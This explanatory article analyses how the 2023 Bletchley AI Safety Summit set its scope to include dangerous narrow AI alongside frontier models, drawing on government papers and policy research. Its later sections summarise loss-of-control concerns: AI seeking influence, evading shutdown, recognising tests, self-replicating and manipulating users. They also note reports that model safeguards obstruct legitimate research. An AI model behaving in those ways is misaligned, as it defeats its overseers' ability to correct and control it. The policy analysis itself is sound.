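# How the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit defined its scope to include narrow AI with dangerous capabilities

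## The summit and the meaning of narrow, general-purpose and frontier AI

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site in Milton Keynes, England. Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, announced it on 7 June in the UK government press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The organisers wanted a small meeting of around 100 participants. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 governments besides the host as confirmed attendees, including the United States and China. It also lists AI developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Tencent, along with universities, civil society groups and the United Nations.

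The meeting's main product was the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand was on the list of attendees but joined the declaration only in October 2024, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration has no legal force. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) uses the heading "Approval of non-binding instruments" for the EU member states' vote to endorse it. They voted on 30 October, before the meeting opened.

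The summit is remembered as a meeting about "frontier AI", roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but the government also put some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities in scope, and the declaration kept a version of that clause. A week after the summit, Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, described the results in a written statement, which a colleague repeated in the Lords as the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Scully wrote about frontier AI throughout and did not mention narrow AI.

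What the clause added depends on what the terms mean, and writers on AI policy use several of them loosely. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" are often used interchangeably.

### Four terms

Narrow AI is designed for a single task or a small set of tasks. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction paper for the summit, adds in its glossary that what such a system learns from its task does not automatically transfer to other tasks. For example, a chess program that can beat grandmasters cannot summarise a letter.

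Narrow AI can be powerful. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, gives three examples of "powerful narrow AI": AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and was a major advance in biology; and DALL·E 3, which makes images from written prompts.

A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks. In 2023, people used GPT-4, one of the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT, to write code, translate, answer exam questions and summarise long documents, with varying success. The difference between general-purpose and narrow AI is a matter of degree. DALL·E 3 is broad in the sense that it can draw almost anything a person describes, but it produces only pictures.

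The term "foundation model" refers partly to how developers build a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) adopts a definition from Stanford University researchers, in which a developer trains the model on broad data at scale and people can then adapt it to many later tasks. Standard examples include GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and the original DALL-E, an image generator. DALL-E is therefore a foundation model in one document, while its successor is a narrow system in another. The labels don't flatly contradict each other, since "foundation model" mostly describes training and adaptation, and "narrow" the range of work the finished system does. Whether either label fits still depends a good deal on what one counts as a separate task.

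Most general-purpose models in 2023 were foundation models, so the two terms usually refer to the same systems. The UK government allowed for exceptions in its glossary by describing frontier models as "most often" foundation models.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if somebody misused it or if people could not control it. Anderljung and colleagues give four examples:

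- enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- carrying out cyber attacks on a catastrophic scale
- escaping human control by deception

They concede that it is unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous". In the best-known case in their paper, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as toxic.

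### Breadth and hazard are separate properties

Breadth is how many tasks a system can do, and hazard is how much harm it could do. The drug-discovery system had very little breadth, but it could be quite hazardous if used by someone with a chemistry laboratory and bad intentions. Although the toxicity of the new molecules was only predicted, and somebody would still have had to synthesise them, the system had a dangerous capability.

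It is just as easy to find broad systems that are fairly harmless. Anderljung and colleagues illustrate four levels of risk with four imaginary systems. At the bottom is a chatbot that can answer primary-school questions about biology and some secondary-school ones. The other three are all "general-purpose personal assistants", so their breadth is about the same, and yet each belongs at a different level:

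- An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new ideas, poses no severe risk that anyone has discovered, though much remains uncertain.
- An assistant that can help to develop vaccines, and without strong safeguards could also predict which pathogens would escape them, poses some severe risks and has some safe uses.
- An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture without help is at the top.

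This scale ranks systems by what they can do in biology, regardless of how many other things they can do.

The best reason for treating a model's breadth as a sign of hazard is that breadth makes hazard hard to measure. Nobody can test a model on every task it might be good at. Its abilities also change after release, when users find better prompts, connect it to tools such as search engines, or fine-tune it (train it further on data for a particular task). Anderljung and colleagues call this the "unexpected capabilities problem", and it is much less serious for a chess program. It makes sense to be wary of a broad, highly capable and new model before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

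This is a good argument for paying attention to broad models, but not for ignoring a narrow model whose hazard is already known. The literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* similarly argues that legal definitions using terms for a system's form, such as "artificial general intelligence", can miss what matters for safety and law, because dangerous capabilities may appear in systems that are not fully general. Its examples of AI that people might already be able to misuse in biology include large language models, which are broad, and biological design tools, which are narrow.

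### Where "frontier AI" came from

The UK government used the word "frontier" before it had an official definition. In its press release of 7 June, the government promised that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and called OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic the three most advanced "frontier AI labs", but it didn't define either phrase.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, gave a detailed definition of frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". To qualify, a model must be both broad and potentially dangerous. The paper's 24 authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and a range of universities and think tanks, though not every author endorsed every claim.

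The definition includes the word "could" because the paper called for developers to assess risks before and during training, when nobody yet knows what a model will be able to do. It argued that the foundation models in use in mid-2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, but that regulators would be prudent to assume the next generation might. As a rough first filter, it suggested the amount of computation used in training, and mentioned a figure of 10^26 operations, perhaps more than anyone had used for a single model by then. Such a filter would catch large training runs but miss a small specialised model, regardless of its capabilities.

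Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023), a law firm's commentary from the day before the summit, traces much of the meeting's focus to this paper and notes that the paper's definition leaves out narrow models. The June press release shows that at least the word "frontier" had reached the government earlier. The firm is right about narrow models, and the paper is blunter than the commentary suggests. Its definition "excludes narrow models, even when these models could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The paper mentions models that optimise for the toxicity of compounds or the virulence of pathogens, so the exclusion was written with hazardous models in mind.

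A footnote adds one qualification, which is that a foundation model counts as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it until it posed a severe risk in a narrow domain. The danger can therefore be highly specialised, but the exclusion still applies to systems that were narrow from the start.

Bristows presents broad deployment as the crucial difference between the two kinds of model. Companies release general-purpose models through chatbots and programming interfaces, and other firms then build them into many kinds of products. The paper also describes this, but the reason it gives for excluding narrow models is the developer's intention. Someone who builds a model to maximise toxicity means to cause harm, or can at least foresee it. Existing laws should already cover such a person, and where they do not, Anderljung and colleagues call changing them "appropriate and urgent". The developer's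 state of mind also makes liability easier to establish. They therefore saw dangerous narrow models as a separate problem that governments should still address, but with more targeted solutions.

This argument works well for a model that somebody builds as a weapon. It works less well for the drug-discovery system in the paper's footnote, which was a tool for finding medicines until researchers gave it a different goal. The maker of such a tool may have had no bad intentions, in which case a law against deliberately building dangerous models would not apply. One could reply that the misuse was foreseeable, but then the same is true of many general-purpose models, which weakens the contrast that justified the exclusion.

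The paper argues that frontier models need special rules partly because AI capabilities spread quickly once they exist, through publication, imitation or theft. Yet two of its five examples are narrow systems. StyleGAN, which generates realistic human faces, was released openly by the chip company NVIDIA. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 in November 2020, and about two years later researchers released OpenFold, a similarly capable system that needed much less training data. The paper warns that some of its examples may be harmless. Even so, the speed at which a capability spreads seems to have little to do with how general the model is.

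The authors did not all agree on the definition either. Defining frontier AI by its danger has a drawback, because a regulator must estimate how dangerous a model might be before deciding whether the rules apply. Some preferred to define it as development that aims at new and broad capabilities, whether or not anyone has assessed the danger.

The industry chose something close to this alternative later in July, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This definition replaces hazard with breadth and a comparison with the state of the art. It again excludes narrow systems, this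 time without any argument about intentions. Taken literally, it also excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced one. The Forum has since fixed this problem, but narrow systems remain excluded. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months.

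The UK government acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI for the summit built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors", but it named none of them. Its wording is much closer to the Forum's than to that of Anderljung and colleagues. The government defined frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The words "match or" mean that the definition covers the leading models of 2023, and hazard is again not part of it. The government used hazard separately to decide what the summit should cover, and on that basis it included some of the narrow systems that both earlier definitions had left out, alongside frontier AI.

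## The September 2023 scope statement and its four-box diagram

The government explained which systems it had in mind in the introduction paper, which it published on 25 September 2023, just over five weeks before the summit. That date comes from the UK government's publication page. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* gives 26 September, but the government page is better evidence because the government published the paper.

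The UK government had already announced five objectives for the summit in early September, and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament repeated them on 19 September. Three refer to frontier AI: a shared understanding of its risks, a process for international collaboration on its safety, and measures that individual organisations should take. The other two, on safety research and on using AI for good, refer to AI in general. The introduction paper lists the same five objectives, none of which mentions narrow AI. The narrow-AI clause therefore widened the range of systems the summit could consider without adding an objective specific to narrow AI.

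### The opening of the scope section

The scope section is headed "what is Frontier AI?", so readers could easily assume that frontier AI was the whole scope. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the event would focus "only" on frontier AI, though it quoted the government's words on narrow systems later in the same article.

The UK government wrote that it would choose types of system "based on the risks they may pose", and that these risks could come from AI's most dangerous capabilities. It expected to find such capabilities at the frontier of general-purpose AI and, "in some cases", in "specific narrow AI which can hold potentially dangerous capabilities".

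A general-purpose model is in scope if it is at the frontier, without anyone having to show that it is dangerous, whereas a narrow system must have a dangerous capability. This difference is defensible because a specialised system's job suggests which hazards to check for, and a broad model has no single job.

The statement then defines frontier AI, though the government treated this definition as provisional. It planned to discuss the definition with the summit's attendees, and said that the UK was still working out where the frontier was and where it might move. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that the term's meaning had been "a contentious issue before we started the process" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

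The government then argued that action was urgent because companies might soon release models many times more powerful than the existing ones. It thought that even the developers would find it hard to predict what these models could do, and that by default a wide range of people could get access to them, including some with bad intentions. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that GPT-4 had cost a rumoured $60 million to train, and that he expected the models of 2024 to have 10 to 100 times that investment behind them.

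This is mainly an argument about general-purpose models. The worry about access applies to narrow ones too, since a company can release those openly, as NVIDIA did with its face generator. But the developer of a specialised model usually has a much better idea of what it will be able to do, so unpredictability is a weak reason to include narrow AI.

### The diagram

The government illustrated the scope with a diagram of four boxes, and used it again in its October discussion paper. There the UK government also provided a text description, with these contents:

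| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities (e.g. AI models for bioengineering) | Low-risk narrow systems |
| General models | Frontier AI (e.g. cutting-edge large language models) | Sub-frontier foundation models |

The description sorts the boxes only into "in scope" and "out of scope" and names no axes. The boxes' contents suggest a grid, with breadth on one axis and something like risk on the other.

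"Something like risk" is as precise as one can be, because the dividing line is different for the two kinds of system. What matters for a narrow system is danger. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it presumably belongs with the low-risk systems, since nobody can do much harm with a strong Go player. What matters for a general model is how it compares with the best models of the day. Being near the top is a reasonable proxy for danger, but it is still a proxy, and it leads to some odd results:

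- Suppose someone takes a general model that is a little behind the leaders and fine-tunes it on biological data until it can help to design a pathogen. It is still a sub-frontier foundation model, and so out of scope, while a specialised model with exactly the same ability is in scope.
- A model can leave the scope without becoming any safer. If "today's most advanced models" means the best at any given time, a dangerous model becomes sub-frontier once its competitors have improved enough. If it means the best models of September 2023, the line stays put, but before long a great many general models will be above it.
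- Some narrow systems don't fit in either box. A program that screens job applications and discriminates against women is not low-risk for the applicants, but it has no dangerous capability of the kind the government had in mind.

The fine-tuning case is plausible. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that people usually fine-tune a model on data from one domain, such as biology or cooking. He thought most of this would be benign but some would be malign, and noted that OpenAI had announced two days earlier that it was making fine-tuning easier. Anderljung and colleagues had dealt with such cases in July by counting a foundation model as frontier AI if fine-tuning could make it dangerous enough. The government's definition has no equivalent rule. A heavily fine-tuned model is arguably a narrow system with a dangerous capability, which would bring it into scope through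 the narrow box. That is probably the sensible reading, but it means the narrow box covers more than its single example suggests.

These irregularities matter little if the diagram is only a guide to the agenda of a two-day meeting. The diagram did not require anyone to get a licence to build a system in the upper left box. The irregularities would be more serious in a law, where a company could avoid an obligation by keeping its model slightly less capable than the leading ones.

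### Two reasons for including narrow AI

The government gave two reasons for looking beyond general-purpose models. It could not be sure whether the most dangerous future systems would be specialised or broad, and it could not know how much risk might come from "the use of narrow AI as tools for general AI".

If the aim is to examine the riskiest systems, and nobody knows whether those will be broad or specialised, it would be a mistake to exclude specialised ones in advance.

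In a separate paper on how frontier AI might develop, the UK government noted that more narrowly capable AI could perform best in some uses. If one of those uses is dangerous, the most dangerous system for that purpose could well be a narrow one. The paper also raised the possibility of combining narrow systems to make more general ones, in which case today's specialised models might become components of future general AI.

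However, the argument could justify a much wider scope than the government chose. Nobody knew how large or how new the riskiest systems would be either, but the diagram leaves out every foundation model below the frontier. The government could reply that a weaker general model is unlikely to be riskier than a stronger one. This is plausible if both models have the same training and safeguards, but less so if one is freely available for anybody to modify.

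The argument also gives no reason to think that any narrow system is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues had already cited the drug-discovery system that turned up known chemical weapons, and had called for targeted regulation of dangerous narrow models. A hazard that researchers have already found is a stronger reason to put a type of system on the agenda than a doubt about the future. The government's bioengineering example suggests this kind of hazard, but the introduction paper doesn't explain why such models might be dangerous.

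It is also hard to tell whether general models are the riskiest AI systems by testing only general models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes evaluations of frontier AI systems since November 2023. Evaluations like these can show how the risks from general models are changing, but not how they compare with the risks from specialised systems, which would have to be tested too.

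The argument about tools is that a general model can be combined with specialised programs. A person could ask the model for something in ordinary language, and the model would select a suitable program, prepare the input, run the program, interpret the output and choose the next step. The person could then get a specialised task done without knowing how to use the program, even if the general model isn't good at the task itself.

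There was some evidence for this by 2023. Anderljung and colleagues compare an AI model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools. Language models were already learning to use calculators and search engines, and better tools can make the combined system more capable even if the model stays the same. Anderljung and colleagues also report a more worrying experiment, in which researchers connected a language model to the internet and an automated laboratory, and let it run code and read the hardware's documentation. They found that it would sometimes plan and carry out workable methods of making illegal drugs and chemical weapons.

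The tools in that experiment were mostly ordinary software and equipment, so it shows the general mechanism rather than the particular danger of narrow AI. The UK government's discussion paper addresses narrow AI more directly. It lists "team-work" between narrow and more general models among the ways frontier AI could become more capable, and cites HuggingGPT, a system in which ChatGPT passes tasks to specialised models. Such improvements need little computing power, so many people could make them if they had easy access to a trained model. At the summit, participants in one discussion expected new models to gain abilities by connecting to other systems. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries 1 November* (2023), the number of possible combinations makes the results hard to anticipate before release.

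The mechanism is credible, but it fits badly with the diagram, which classifies each system separately. A program that predicts protein shapes may pose little risk by itself and still supply a missing step when a general model uses it. If so, some low-risk narrow systems also deserve attention, but the diagram puts all of them out of scope.

One could also accept the argument about tools and conclude that the summit needed to discuss only frontier AI. If the danger lies in what a general model can do with its tools, evaluators should test general models with those tools attached. The best reply is that there may be too many combinations of models and tools to test, so it makes sense to look directly at the few tools that would be most hazardous, whether a person or an AI used them. But this reply works only if we already know that some narrow systems are hazardous, and neither of the government's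 reasons establishes that.

### Two meanings of "narrow AI"

The sentences that introduce these reasons are confusing. The UK government wrote that it would be important to consider frontier AI alongside "the risks of this technology in use cases", then added, "We refer to this sometimes as narrow AI systems." The phrase "this technology" presumably refers to frontier AI, so "narrow AI" here means frontier AI put to a particular use.

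This contradicts the glossary at the end of the same paper, where narrow AI means a specialised system. The two meanings cover almost entirely different things. Law firms were already using frontier models to automate legal work, and companies were using them to help call-centre staff. These are narrow uses of broad models, which have learned things that are useful for many other tasks. A model that only designs proteins is itself narrow, and it need not be built on a frontier model.

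The glossary entry for frontier AI may explain the mix-up. It ends with the statement that frontier AI "can then enable narrow use cases", and narrow use cases are easy to confuse with narrow AI. A general model is still general when a company sells it for a specific use, such as legal work.

If "narrow AI" means particular uses of frontier AI, the clause adds no new models and only directs attention to how people use the ones already in scope. If it means specialised systems, the clause adds models that Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately excluded.

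The government is much more likely to have intended the second interpretation. The scope section opens by contrasting "specific narrow AI" with general-purpose AI, and the diagram puts AI models for bioengineering in a separate box from frontier AI. Both reasons also depend on this interpretation. Whether the riskiest future system will be narrow or general is a sensible question only if these are two kinds of system. And "narrow AI as tools for general AI" would be backwards if narrow AI were an application of general AI, because the general model would be the tool.

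The UK government's discussion paper gives another, slightly different definition of narrow AI: a system that "performs well on a single task or narrow set of tasks", such as playing chess or sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative). This definition is based on what a system does well, while the introduction paper's is based on what its developers designed it to do. The two usually give the same result, but they could classify a failed attempt at a general model differently if it turned out to be good at only one thing.

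More seriously, neither glossary defines "dangerous capabilities", the phrase that determines whether a narrow system is in scope. The introduction paper's glossary has only five entries, one of which is for mass automation, which the government had decided to leave to others. The discussion paper defines "capabilities" as the range of things a system can do and how well it does them, but gives no threshold at which a capability becomes dangerous. Readers had to work this out from the single example of bioengineering and the types of harm the government listed.

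### What changed by 31 October

The UK government updated the introduction paper three times, according to the log on its publication page. The first update changed the date of an online question session with Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, the second added a summary of the events held before the summit, and the third added a list of confirmed attendees. The log lists no change to the scope or the glossary.

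The wording does vary a little between copies, though. A PDF version, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, already has the new date for Donelan's session, so it isn't the very first release, but it lacks some of the later material. It differs from the web version of 31 October in three places that bear on narrow AI:

- The PDF refers to the risks of frontier AI in "certain use cases", and the web version just to "use cases".
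- The PDF defines AI as "products and services" that are adaptable and autonomous, and the web version defines it as "software" with those properties.
- In the PDF, what a narrow system learns will not automatically transfer "to a wide variety of tasks". The web version drops those last words, so that the knowledge will not automatically transfer at all.

The change from products to software is an improvement for this purpose, because a hazardous model on a laboratory's computer is clearly software, whether or not anyone has turned it into a product. The shorter definition of narrow AI is slightly worse. A model trained on protein data might well be useful for several related jobs in biology, and the longer wording makes it clearer that such a model is still narrow. But the practical difference is small, since both versions allow for a "narrow set of tasks".

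These look like ordinary edits rather than a change of policy, and the two formats may have differed from the start. Both contain the same important passages: the statement that some narrow AI is in scope, the definition of frontier AI, the two reasons and the confusing remark about use cases. The government did not clarify what it meant by narrow AI, despite five weeks of consultation and 24 planned events.

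### Misuse and loss of control

The UK government also defined the scope by type of harm, naming two categories of risk for the summit to focus on. Misuse risks arise when new AI capabilities help "a bad actor", for example to carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. The government warned that this could cause significant harm, including loss of life. Loss-of-control risks could come from advanced systems that people would want to align "with our values and intentions". The paper gives no example of loss of control and doesn't explain how it might happen.

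The government expected these harms to come mainly from frontier AI, and otherwise only "in a small number of cases through very specific narrow systems". This is more restrictive than the opening of the scope section, where the government wrote "in some cases". It cited no evidence for the claim and did not list the cases. "Very specific" could mean that only a few particular systems qualify or that the systems are highly specialised.

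The introduction paper also does not connect each risk with a kind of system, and the government attempted to do so only in later documents. Misuse is easier to connect with narrow AI than loss of control is, because the paper's examples of misuse include a biological attack and the diagram's example of narrow AI is bioengineering. A program that proposes protein sequences can give dangerous answers, but it is difficult to see how it could resist correction. It might still add to the danger if a general system that had escaped human control could use it, so the argument about tools may be the best link between narrow AI and loss of control.

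The next paragraph no longer mentioned narrow systems. The government described the summit as "looking specifically at frontier AI safety" and wanted countries to work together against misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. It did not mention misuse by governments.

### Why the government left out wider harms

The government defined AI safety much more broadly than misuse and loss of control. It noted that there was no universally agreed definition, and proposed one about preventing and reducing the harm that AI does, whether or not anybody intends it. The harm can be physical, psychological or economic, and can affect anyone from one person to the whole world. The definition would clearly cover harm from a hiring program that discriminates.

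The government left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation out of the summit's focus on the grounds that others were already working on them. It did not argue that these issues were unrelated to safety or less important. It cited existing work on other harms by the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, along with each country's domestic policy. The summit should be "complementary and not duplicative", and with room for only about 100 participants it could not cover everything.

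There was some truth in this. Bristows notes that a G7 report in September had listed disinformation, privacy, intellectual property and human rights among its priorities, and that the G7 published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October. Bristows's list does not include mass automation, and it could cover bias only under human rights. The domestic part of the argument was weaker, because the white paper on AI regulation that the government pointed to "makes no regulatory changes", as the technology law professor Lilian Edwards objected in Infosecurity Magazine.

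Because the summit left these harms to others, its narrow-AI clause covered few systems. These are the harms that most people would associate with narrow AI. Programs that screen job applicants, recognise faces or recommend videos are all narrow, and the usual complaints about them concern discrimination, privacy and misinformation.

In practice the government did not exclude wider harms entirely. In its summary of 31 October, it acknowledged that people at the events before the summit had raised deepfakes, bias and job losses, and it described the summit as "predominantly" about frontier AI. Clifford later told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he regarded bias as a safety risk and that one of the summit's discussions had covered it. The UK's new AI Safety Institute had shown participants a model that gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class.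 But Clifford was concerned with powerful new systems that he expected people to use throughout society. A narrow system that discriminated in the same way would still have been outside the scope.

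## The discussion paper and the roundtables: which risks were tied to which systems

By October 2023 the summit covered frontier AI and some narrow AI, and focused on two risks, misuse and loss of control. The UK government never formally divided the risks between the systems, but the discussion paper and annexes it published for the summit, the programme, and its accounts of the discussions contain enough about each risk to reconstruct a rough division.

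The discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, is the most detailed of them. The UK government published it on 25 October, a week before the summit, to inform the discussions, and stated that it did not represent government policy. Experts including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan commented on it. The government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, describes it as one part of a three-part report, with annexes on generative AI and on the future of frontier AI.

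### What the discussion paper left out

The UK government reprinted its four-box diagram near the start of the discussion paper, and the diagram still showed narrow AI for bioengineering as in scope. Directly below, the government said that the paper would not cover "powerful narrow AI" such as AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3, which cannot do as wide a variety of tasks, because of its "limited focus".

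This is a test of breadth alone, whereas the diagram sorts narrow systems by how dangerous they are. The government made no exception for dangerous narrow systems, so participants received a long briefing on one of the two boxes in scope and, officially, nothing on the other. The diagram might have excluded the three examples anyway because they are fairly harmless, which is plausible for AlphaGo and arguable for the other two.

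The government did not keep strictly to this exclusion. It cited image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Imagen to show how quickly frontier AI was improving. Its list of notable achievements from 2022 and 2023 includes the discovery of new algorithms for multiplying matrices, a highly specialised task. These examples are defensible because these systems and frontier models both come from deep learning. Narrow systems also appear in the chapters on risk, where their inclusion matters more.

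### Misuse: biological tools as aids

The chapter on misuse covers cyber attacks, disinformation and "dual use science", meaning research that people can use for good or harm. In science, the main worry was that a frontier model could help somebody get a biological or chemical weapon. The UK government wrote that existing models could give users tailored instructions for laboratory work, and had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments.

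The government added that people could combine these abilities with "narrower biological AI design tools". It gave the examples of RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, and AlphaFold2, a version of the system it had excluded at the start. It wrote that narrower tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions, and could help people engineer biological agents with a combination of desired properties. Developers often release such tools openly, which makes it hard to build in safeguards.

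These claims are about the tools themselves. A trained biologist could use RFdiffusion without a chatbot, so the hazard, whatever its size, does not depend on frontier AI. The government separately applied its September argument about tools to biology, claiming that frontier AI can instruct specialised systems and make them more accessible.

In 2023 the evidence for this second claim was thin. The government cited ChemCrow, a system that connects a language model to chemistry tools, so it was extrapolating from chemistry to biology. The evidence is now much better. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a security organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how researchers can give high-level directions to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The agents then write, run and debug the code needed to use biological design tools. NTI's interviews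 suggest that the models' safeguards often get in the way of legitimate research as well. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers the same combination, even though the Forum's definition of frontier models excludes biological tools. General models can clearly operate these tools, though none of this shows that anyone has done harm this way.

The government also thought that frontier AI might one day have similar design abilities. The narrow-AI clause would then matter less for misuse, because frontier models are already in scope. It would still matter for tools that anyone can download, since a malicious user could turn to those once a company had put safeguards on its general model. This may be one reason the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, expects specialised biological tools to need different measures from frontier models.

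The government was cautious about the size of these risks, noting that experts disagreed about how much AI would threaten biosecurity and that novel laboratory work was still difficult. It was also unclear whether frontier models helped people more than a web search would, because studies had not yet controlled for this. The web search comparison is a good objection to worries about chatbots that supply information, but a weaker one to worries about design tools, since a search engine cannot design a protein. The difficulty of laboratory work counts against both worries.

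Biology is the only field in which the government called the misused tools narrow, but some of its other examples look narrow too. It wrote that AI could power malware that behaves harmlessly until it detects its intended victim. It cited a 2018 conference talk on DeepLocker, a system several years older than the models it counted as frontier AI. It also mentioned criminals who use AI to imitate the voices of people their victims trust. If DALL·E 3 is narrow because it makes only pictures, a program that makes only voices is presumably narrow too. The government did not say whether such abilities were dangerous enough to bring these programs into the summit's scope.

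### Loss of control: mainly general agents

The chapter on loss of control is mostly about future general-purpose agents, which could carry out long sequences of actions in pursuit of a goal. The UK government described two ways people might lose control. They could hand over more and more important decisions to AI until it was difficult to take them back, or AI systems could actively seek influence.

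People can hand over decisions to AI systems that are not general. The government wrote that organisations were already using "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that do not behave in line with human values and intentions. Its examples were recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms that have misdiagnosed patients in the United States or recommended the wrong prescriptions. People still give such systems more control, often because the systems are cheaper than human decision-makers or at least as effective. As the economy comes to depend on AI, restoring human control becomes more expensive and perhaps more dangerous.

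The examples are narrow AI under either of the government's definitions, and they link it to loss of control without involving a general model that uses it as a tool. For example, a hospital might use one program to read scans and another to choose drugs. Neither could resist being switched off, but if the hospital no longer employs anyone who can do the work, its managers may not dare to switch them off.

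The examples given for this connection are closer to ordinary malfunctions than to loss of control. For its claim about misaligned systems, the government cited *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Kumar and colleagues, which is about deployed AI that does not work as people assume it does. A program that recommends the wrong prescription is harmful, but a doctor can overrule it. Such malfunctions become loss of control only if people come to depend on the programs, and the examples do not show that this has happened.

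The narrow systems that the government connected with loss of control were also probably outside the summit's scope. A recommendation algorithm has nothing like the ability to design a pathogen, and the government had left misinformation and bias to other forums. The chapter does not mention the narrow systems that the government had put in scope, such as models for bioengineering.

The idea that AI might actively reduce human control is even harder to apply to narrow systems. According to the government, a system would need both a disposition to do this and the capability to succeed. It considered three relevant capabilities, and nearly all its evidence comes from language models:

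- **Manipulation.** A companion chatbot based on GPT-3 quickly won its users' trust. In an online study with 1,500 participants, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model were more likely to agree with its opinion afterwards.
- **Cyber offence.** Frontier AI was already making attacks easier for people, and future agents might carry them out autonomously.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation.** No system could yet copy itself, survive and adapt online without help, but frontier agents could do some of the relevant tasks.

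A protein-design tool has none of these capabilities. A recommendation algorithm arguably has some power to manipulate people, since it determines what millions of them see, but the government did not make this argument.

Its evidence on disposition, by contrast, comes mostly from narrow systems. The government wrote that researchers had observed many cases of unintended goal-directed behaviour in the lab, and most of the experiments it cited used small agents that play games or act in simulations. Researchers study these agents to learn how training can produce the wrong goals, not because they consider the agents themselves a threat. The government also mentioned that a bad actor could deliberately give an AI system a goal such as self-preservation. Misuse would then cause loss of control, so the two risks are not entirely separate even for general models.

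The government hedged the whole chapter. It acknowledged that many experts thought loss of control was very unlikely, and that some thought the topic distracted from present harms.

### The annexes

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted over 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which contains the clearest argument in any of these documents for taking narrow AI seriously. GO-Science wrote that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, "not the breadth of tasks" at which it matches human performance. GO-Science was arguing against concentrating on artificial general intelligence, AI that would equal people at most cognitive tasks, but the argument applies equally to narrow systems.

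GO-Science also expected capable narrow models to come from many sources. Most of its experts doubted that open-source developers would catch up with the leading companies in general AI, but developers who concentrated on one application and had suitable data might still produce very good specialised models. If so, a meeting with a few large AI companies would not include most of the developers of these models.

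The annex lists eight categories of future risk, most of which could involve a narrow system. For example, a malicious person could gain new capabilities from such a system, and a well-meaning person could apply it to the wrong problem. Loss of human control, in which "an autonomous model" takes harmful actions, is the category that seems to need a more general system. GO-Science listed overreliance on AI separately, whereas the discussion paper treats the gradual handover of decisions as a form of loss of control. Whether narrow AI poses a loss-of-control risk therefore depends partly on whether overreliance counts as loss of control. Under GO-Science's classification, the recommendation and medical algorithms would be examples of overreliance or poor performance.

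GO-Science was more specific about existential risk. It thought a model was more likely to pose such a risk if it had agency, could evade shutdown, could cooperate with other highly capable AI systems, knew when it was being tested or could improve itself. None of these is a specialised skill like protein design. However, one precaution it considered was thinking carefully about which tools a model can access, because they affect the threats it could pose. A narrow system could be one of those tools. This is the closest the annex comes to the government's September argument about "narrow AI as tools for general AI".

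Annex A gives narrow AI its largest role in a scenario where AI disrupts the workforce. A shortage of data-centre capacity is one reason the leading companies turn to narrow systems, which by 2030 are automating work in fields such as accounting and transport. GO-Science placed these "relatively narrow" systems at the frontier, although the government's definition of frontier AI requires a model to be general-purpose. In the scenario, most of the operators consider the systems technically safe, and the harm comes from unemployment, poverty and biased decisions.

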